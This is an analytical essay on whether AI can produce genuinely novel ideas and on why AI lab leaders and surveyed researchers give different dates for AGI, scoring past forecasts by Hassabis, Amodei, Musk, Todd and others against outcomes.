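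The best controlled evidence on AI's taste comes from AI research. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited more than 100 specialists in language processing. Some wrote research proposals, and others scored these and a language model's proposals without knowing which were which. The reviewers rated the model's ideas more novel than the human ones (5.6 against 4.8 out of 10) and perhaps slightly less feasible.

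In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), the same researchers had 43 specialists each spend more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea, which came from either a person or the model. Blinded reviewers then scored the finished projects. The scores of the model's ideas fell much further than those of the human ideas on every measure, including novelty, and on many measures the human ideas now scored higher. The model had been good at writing proposals that sounded original, so a test of creativity that judges only proposals can overrate its ideas, as can an Einstein test in which the judges read only the abstract.

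These experiments used a model from 2024, so they don't show how good today's systems are at producing ideas. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had much the same outcome.

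Two cases are very few. Agents that produced acceptable work half the time would still fail in both cases a quarter of the time. The authors may also have favoured their own approach to the question. But the result agrees with what OpenAI's researchers said in the autumn, when they credited people with most of the important ideas behind the company's new models.

### When every model has the same idea

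Models also tend to repeat themselves. When Si and colleagues had their model generate 4,000 ideas on a topic, only about 200 were distinct. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues gave open-ended requests to more than 70 models and found that different companies' models often gave very similar answers. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models described it as a river, and nearly all the rest described it as a weaver.

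People who use the models can also produce more similar work. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had about 300 people write very short stories, some with ideas from a model. Readers thought the stories written with AI help were better, and the least creative writers gained the most. But these stories were more similar to one another.

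Variety matters more for science than the quality of the average idea. A field advances partly because different people try different things, and one odd approach may be the one that works. If 100 laboratories rely on models with the same habits, they may all repeat the same few attempts. But in August, despite repetition among 60 copies of Claude, two found what the others had missed. This suggests that a large and well-organised search can make up for a lack of variety, provided that something reliable checks the results.

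### Does AGI need this kind of creativity?

The usual argument is that AGI is not close because general intelligence includes the ability to invent, and AI can't invent. AI's mathematical results in 2026 make it hard to defend the claim that AI can't invent solutions to problems it is given. It is still plausible that AI can't invent new theories or genres, though there is little evidence either way.

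The first claim depends on whose intelligence AGI has to match. Being unable to devise a theory as Einstein did is no obstacle to Legg's minimal AGI, because most people never devise a theory either. But ordinary people are creative in smaller ways, such as making up bedtime stories, improvising repairs and, as children, constantly inventing games. A model can already do much of this when judged on a single attempt. The similarity of its stories becomes obvious only to someone who reads a thousand of them, and a typical person might not produce a thousand very different stories either.

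Hassabis's higher bar is a reasonable definition of full AGI, but it requires more than any one person has achieved. He wants a single system that could produce original work at this level in every field, whereas Einstein and Picasso each did so in only one. A system could therefore match any particular human being and still fall short of his definition.

Another objection is that human invention may itself be recombination. General relativity joined Riemann's geometry to a principle about falling bodies, and many celebrated ideas look like similar combinations once historians have traced their sources. If creativity is only recombination, models should be good at it, because they have read far more than any person. Keating's comment about familiar ideas that nobody had put together would then describe creativity rather than express a reservation about it.

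Sceptics can reply that recombination explains where the parts of an idea come from but not how anyone picks the right ones. A thousand known ideas can form 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million groups of three, nearly all of them useless. Einstein also had to discard the idea of a universal time, which a search through combinations of accepted ideas would keep returning to. This is a good reply, but it reduces the obstacle to a problem of judgement about which combinations to try and which assumptions to drop. AI has recently made progress on that problem wherever a result could be checked, and much less elsewhere.

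A lack of creativity in AI could also delay AGI indirectly, if the discoveries that AGI still needs, such as a method for continual learning, take real invention. But people have supplied nearly all such ideas so far and can go on doing so, with AI to test them faster. The lack would then limit how much AI speeds up its own development, but would not stop that development.

In his Stanford talk, Hassabis said that creativity, taste, original thinking and the ability to connect different fields would remain valuable in people, according to Infobae. This is consistent with his definition of AGI, under which machines would have these abilities too, because a skill can keep its value after machines acquire it. People still pay to watch human chess players, who have had no chance against computers for about twenty years, and a person with good taste can get more out of a capable machine than a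 person without it, as Alpöge did. Hassabis was giving students career advice, and his remark is no reason to move his date for AGI earlier or later.

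## Why leaders and researchers give different dates, and how earlier forecasts fared

In July 2025 Demis Hassabis gave AGI a 50% chance by 2030. Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts seven months earlier had given high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) about a 20% chance by the same year. There are five common explanations for a gap like this. The two groups may mean different things by AGI, or may have answered at different times. The leaders may know about models that nobody else has seen. They may have reasons to exaggerate. Or their laboratories may attract people who already expected AGI soon. The leaders' dates deserve extra weight if they are based on private knowledge, and less if they are exaggerated to promote their companies.

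### One winter, two sets of dates

It is fairer to compare researchers' survey answers from December 2024 with what lab leaders said that winter than with the leaders' dates from autumn 2026, which most comparisons use. Sam Altman wrote in January 2025 that "we are now confident we know how to build AGI" but gave no date, while the other leaders were more specific.

| Forecaster | Winter of 2024–25 | Years implied | Latest forecast | Years implied |
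|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts respondents | 50% chance of HLMI by 2042 | 2042 | No later survey | — |
| Hassabis | AGI "probably three to five years away" | 2028 to early 2030 | Two to three years (October 2026) | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Amodei | Powerful capabilities "in the next 2-3 years" | 2027 to early 2028 | A hunch of one to three years (February 2026) | 2027 to early 2029 |
| Musk | "Increasingly likely" that AI surpasses any single human by the end of 2025 | 2025 | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest (January 2026) | 2026 or 2027 |

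The difference in when leaders and researchers were asked does little to explain why they disagreed. The middle of Hassabis's range in January 2025 was early 2029, already 13 years before the survey's median, and the middle of Amodei's was about 15 years before it.

The middle of Hassabis's October forecast is slightly later than the middle of the one he made 21 months earlier. In between, he had changed his forecast to five to ten years, and opinion in the industry shifted in a similar way. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, enthusiasts had hoped that training models to reason about mathematics and code would also improve them at messier work. This mostly didn't happen as 2025 went on, and the excitement faded. That may be why Hassabis's dates got later for a while, though he didn't say so.

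The gap between leaders and researchers may still look larger than it is because they were asked at different times. If the researchers' median had kept moving as it did from 2023 to 2024, it would now be around 2034, only five years after the middle of Hassabis's range. The median in the small Cybernews poll that Playtech reported is even closer, though that poll used an easier definition.

### How much definitions and private knowledge explain

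To count as high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a system must do manual work and cost less than people, but most leaders' definitions of AGI require neither. On Metaculus, where many of the same people answer both questions, the date for "weakly general AI" is about four years earlier than the date for the stricter version. A purely cognitive definition might raise the researchers' 20% to 25% or 30%, which would close at most a third of the gap between them and the leaders. Even an increase of that size is uncertain, because the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave later dates for a definition that leaves out physical skill.

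Laboratories clearly have private knowledge. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 on 20 December 2024, while AI Impacts was collecting answers. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, o3 raised the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, from 2% to 24%. OpenAI's staff knew before the researchers did, but the public found out soon afterwards, and laboratories seem to be months rather than years ahead of what they release. Their private knowledge should therefore help most with short-term forecasts, yet the leaders' best-known mistakes are on forecasts of a year or less.

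Private knowledge is a more plausible explanation for the gap in 2026. METR's report on Anthropic, based mostly on evidence that the public can't see, moved Eli Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher by about three years. If a redacted summary can change an outsider's forecast that much, the full data could reasonably affect an insider's. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic of intelligence explosions who says the report "is missing too much". The article adds that METR's own Ajeya Cotra agrees that the debate urgently needs more and better concrete evidence. But private knowledge can't explain much of the gap in early 2025, since the leaders had been giving short dates well before there was an acceleration to hide.

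### Who goes to work at an AGI laboratory

AI researchers disagree so widely that selection alone could explain why lab leaders expect AGI sooner. Suppose a quarter of researchers give AGI a 60% chance by 2030 and the rest give about 7%, for an average of 20%. A group drawn from them would average 50% if about 81% of its members came from the optimistic quarter. That would happen if the optimists were about 13 times as likely as the others to found or join a lab that aims at AGI. A factor that large is plausible, because in 2010 almost nobody who thought AGI was 50 years away would have started such a company.

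Shane Legg is the clearest example. Frontier Voices' *Predictions*, a weak source, reports that in 2009 he gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. If that is right, his forecast can't have come from secret results at DeepMind or a wish to please Google's shareholders, because he and Hassabis founded DeepMind in 2010 and Google bought it in 2014.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that the surveys, too, may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. People who expect little from AI tend not to spend their careers on it, so even the researchers' 20% may be higher than an impartial expert's estimate.

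None of this shows which group is right. People who expected large neural networks to keep improving were more likely to join these laboratories, and they have been right about that so far. But agreement among the leaders is weak evidence for their forecasts, because most people who disagreed would have worked elsewhere.

### Are the leaders selling something?

AI lab leaders are "outrageously motivated as company heads to state timelines as short as possible", according to a reader's comment on *The case for AGI by 2030*, a March 2025 article by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. The commenter compares them to cryptocurrency executives discussing the future of cryptocurrency. The suspicion is reasonable, because a company that seems close to AGI can sell its shares for more and can more easily hire people who want to be there when it happens.

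In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus extends the charge to people outside the companies, arguing that campaigners who warned of imminent AGI gave the laboratories "essentially free publicity", made them wealthy, and encouraged governments to want the technology. He may well be right about these effects, but a forecast that enriches a company can still be honest, or even correct.

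Short dates can also hurt the companies by alarming governments, which can restrict what a laboratory sells. Yet Hassabis has aimed some of his urgent language at governments, as Tom's Guide reported, and Amodei has asked the whole industry to slow down. A cynic can answer that a pause hurts the leading company least if it binds everyone, and that large companies can afford regulation better than small ones. So these appeals don't prove that the leaders are sincere, but they do make it harder to believe that the dates are only advertising, since a company that only wanted to advertise wouldn't ask to be slowed down.

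Self-interest can also lead people to forecast later dates. Yann LeCun's start-up needs investors to believe that language models are a dead end, but people rarely treat this as a reason to discount his views.

Some people who neither work for an AI lab nor own shares in one also give very early dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and now directs the AI Futures Project, expects an intelligence explosion in 2027, and Mother Jones quotes him as "scared, sad, and angry" about it. Such forecasts are good evidence that people don't need a commercial motive to give early dates. They are weaker evidence that the dates are right, because these forecasters form a small circle who read and persuade one another. Mother Jones notes that Cotra is married to Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board. Groups that study the dangers of AI also get more money and attention when those dangers seem close.

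Forecasters with less at stake fall in between. According to *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, the forecasting group Samotsvety gives AGI about a 28% chance by 2030, and in February 2026 Metaculus users gave it 25% by 2029 and 50% by 2033. A straight line between the two Metaculus figures gives about 31% by 2030. Selection, private knowledge and motive would together have to explain the remaining gap of some 20 percentage points between these forecasters and Hassabis.

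Selection probably explains most of those 20 points, because it requires only that people act on what they believe. Private knowledge may explain a few of them, and perhaps more now than in 2025. Motive probably affects which forecasts leaders repeat in public, and how confidently they phrase them, more than it affects what they believe. Dividing the gap among these causes is a judgement, since nobody has measured what the leaders would say if they had nothing to gain.

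### What one event can tell us

We need to score the forecasts to see whose are better, because the reasons they differ don't show this. A common method is the Brier score, which squares the difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. For example, Legg gives minimal AGI before 2028 a 65% chance. If it happens, he would score about 0.12 and a sceptic who gave it 20% would score 0.64. If it doesn't, Legg would score about 0.42 and the sceptic 0.04.

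| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.35² ≈ 0.12 | 0.65² ≈ 0.42 |
| 20% | 0.80² = 0.64 | 0.20² = 0.04 |

One of the two forecasts will look far better than the other in January 2028, but we shouldn't conclude much from that. Suppose we start out thinking that 65% and 20% are equally likely to be the right probability. If the event happens, the chance that 65% was right rises from 50% to only 0.65/(0.65 + 0.20), or about 76%. If it doesn't happen, the chance that 20% was right rises to 0.80/(0.80 + 0.35), or about 70%. We would typically need six or seven independent events of the same kind to be 95% sure which probability was right.

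AGI will arrive at most once. Anyone who wants to know whom to trust therefore has to look at forecasts of other things.

### Todd's eighteen months

The most useful recent comparison is Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd revisited the trends he had projected in his March 2025 article and questions from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which he joined in August 2025. He also included the December 2024 survey of researchers, the *AI 2027* scenario and public statements by company leaders. These predictions were not a random sample.

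He compares numerical predictions with the measured results, and for his own formal forecasts he also checks whether the result fell inside the range he gave. He uses his judgement to grade the looser claims in his article as on track or too slow.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
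| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most panellists: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most panellists: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
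| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| AI solves a mathematics problem on the scale of a Millennium Prize problem | Surveyed researchers: about 2054; Todd: 7% by December 2027 | Apparently September 2026 |

Todd finds that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic. He suggests that readers could have done well by assuming that whatever the leaders expected within six months would take six to 18 months. He estimates that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, which makes it one of the most accurate forecasts he looked at. For three of his own five formal forecasts, the outcome fell within his range, and the other two forecasts were much too slow. He may also have been too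 optimistic about total revenue at the end of 2026.

Calling the leaders only a little too optimistic is generous, because 18 months is three times as long as six. The rule can also be read in two ways, with very different results for AGI. If AGI arrives up to a year later than the leaders forecast, Hassabis's "two to three years" becomes two to four, ending in late 2030. If it can take up to three times as long as they forecast, the range becomes two to nine years, ending in late 2035. Todd's 18 months of evidence isn't enough to show which reading holds for longer forecasts.

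The number of underestimates also makes the case look stronger than it is. Todd says a big reason for his errors was that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. He and many others guessed that it would partly slow down, and it didn't. This one wrong guess would produce low forecasts for FrontierMath, programming and time horizons, so they shouldn't count as three independent failures. He also made the mathematical mistake of reading a rise from 2% to 4% as only two points. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, that rise is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%.

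The researchers' forecast of 2054 is the largest miss. It is also strange next to their other answers, because it puts a great mathematical result 12 years after machines can do every task better than people. The two dates don't strictly contradict each other, since a machine could be better than any mathematician and still need years for a problem that has defeated all of them, but it is more likely that respondents didn't compare the two questions. The September result that Todd counts is OpenAI's on Navier–Stokes, which he notes nobody had formally validated. Since then, reviewers have verified Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

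Experts still disagreed widely about this in 2025. When the institute's panel estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, a quarter of the experts put it at about 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less.

### Longer track records

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a more formal test, described in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Between June and October 2022, it brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts and rewarded them for accuracy. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well across all 38, which also covered subjects such as climate change and pandemics.

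Both experts and superforecasters underestimated AI progress, superforecasters especially. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that language models scored well above expectations on three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The experts also expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, according to Gizmodo's *Big tech says superintelligent AI is in sight*, but a Google DeepMind system reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. In 2026, the institute said recent benchmark results suggested that the median expert on its newer panel was also substantially underestimating progress.

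But forecasters haven't always underestimated AI progress. Epoch AI looked at a survey about AI at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The only large error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the forecast was 20 points too low.

The researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2016 also did well. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked 12 milestones and found that their median dates were too early for six and too late for six. Only one result fell outside their 90% range. They had been confident that AI would beat people at the video game Angry Birds, and it hadn't. So experts don't always underestimate AI. They did so mainly when progress sped up and they expected the old rate to continue.

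Forecasts that put AGI further away can be wrong even when most of their assumptions are sound. In a 2020 report, Cotra used the human brain, among other guides, to estimate how much computing power AGI would need, and also estimated how fast the supply would grow. Her dates centred on the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* praises nearly everything about the report except those dates, which it considers about 20 years too late.

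Two people could agree exactly about what AGI requires and still differ by a decade on when it will arrive, because they expect computing to grow at different rates. If AGI needs a billion times as much effective computing as exists today, it is 19 years away with the supply tripling every year, and nine with the supply growing tenfold. Nobody can score Cotra's forecast yet. Astral Codex Ten compares it with the dates that people now find plausible, which could also be wrong.

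### Three famous misses

In March 2025 Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that "in three to six months" the world would be at the point where "AI is writing 90 percent of the code". That had not happened by September 2025, the end of his range. Intelligibberish's *The Prediction Reckoning* (2026) says the truth was "not even close", but the figures it cites, just over 25% for Google in late 2024 and about 30% for Microsoft in April 2025, are both from before the deadline. Anthropic later reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. Amodei was therefore less than a year early about his own company, but plainly wrong about the world's code as a whole, which is what his words suggested.

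Musk wrote in December 2024 that AI would probably "superset the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025". That forecast was wrong under any ordinary reading, and a month after the deadline he named the end of 2026 instead. Altman wrote in January 2025 that "in 2025, we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and "materially change the output of companies". His forecast is harder to grade, partly because the word "may" makes it nearly impossible to disprove. Programmers did start using agents that year, but few companies' output changed materially.

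AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks all three as missed. By September 2026 it had settled five forecasts, and only one had come true. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning that AI could destroy humanity, had predicted that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025. Five forecasts are too few to give a reliable success rate, and the site chooses the most prominent ones, which are likely to be the boldest. Even if it had drawn the five at random from a large collection, the true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 72%. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* lists 44 failures, six of them Musk's, and no successes, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate.

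The State of AI Report, an annual review run by investors, publishes its whole forecasting record. It has graded 69 of its own forecasts from 2018 to 2025 as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. This record is hard to interpret without probabilities, because a forecaster who predicts only likely events will be right more often.

Repeated forecasts may reveal more than single misses. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* points out that Amodei was already forecasting two to three years in 2023, which meant 2025 or 2026. By January 2025 the same forecast meant 2027 or 2028, so his date had slipped by about as much time as had passed. It has slipped more slowly since then, with the middle of his range moving about seven months later in the 13 months to February 2026.

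### From test scores to AGI

Since 2022, forecasts of test scores have mostly been too low, while the best-known forecasts about jobs have been too high. The figures for revenue and AI-assisted work are among the exceptions. A forecast of AGI, as OpenAI's Charter or AI Impacts defines it, is closer to a forecast about jobs than to one about test scores.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, made the most famous forecast about a job. In 2016 he told people to stop training radiologists because "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists". The number of American radiologists grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, according to a count cited by AI Forecast Ledger. In a June 2026 interview quoted in Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), Hinton gave two reasons for his error. He said that AI made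 scans cheaper to read, so hospitals did more of them. He also said that he had based his idea of a radiologist on one former student, who disliked talking to people and spent his days reading scans. Hinton had a fairly good sense of the task that AI would learn, but he misjudged what else the job involved.

Benchmarks have a similar bias towards tasks that are easy to mark. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts based on benchmarks with OpenAI's data on its staff's work. He finds that the length of the tasks that OpenAI's agents finish 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend predicts. Staff may have given the agents harder work as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress. Still, the data come from real projects, and forecasters who rely on benchmarks have to explain the difference.

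In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that METR's best-known graph uses a success threshold of only 50%. A forecaster could predict that graph perfectly and still not know when models will be reliable enough for most jobs.

A benchmark forecaster also doesn't have to decide what would count as AGI. She can extend last year's line on a graph to next year, and the test defines what 100% means. To date AGI, she also needs to know how high the line must go and whether the graph leaves out some abilities. In 2023, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* found that researchers gave at least even odds that AI could build a payment-processing website and fine-tune a language model by 2028, but even odds of HLMI only by 2047. If the website forecast came true, it would show that the researchers understood the trend, but it wouldn't test their view of what AI would still lack,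 which accounts for the other 19 years.

In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania says he thinks the people who predicted that AI would improve very fast have clearly been correct, but asks why growth and employment have barely changed if they were also right that it would transform the world. Not everyone with short timelines is surprised by this, since Todd had expected the economy to carry on much as before for a while. But the weak economic effects so far mean that the leaders' record on capabilities gives little support to forecasts that define AGI by those effects.
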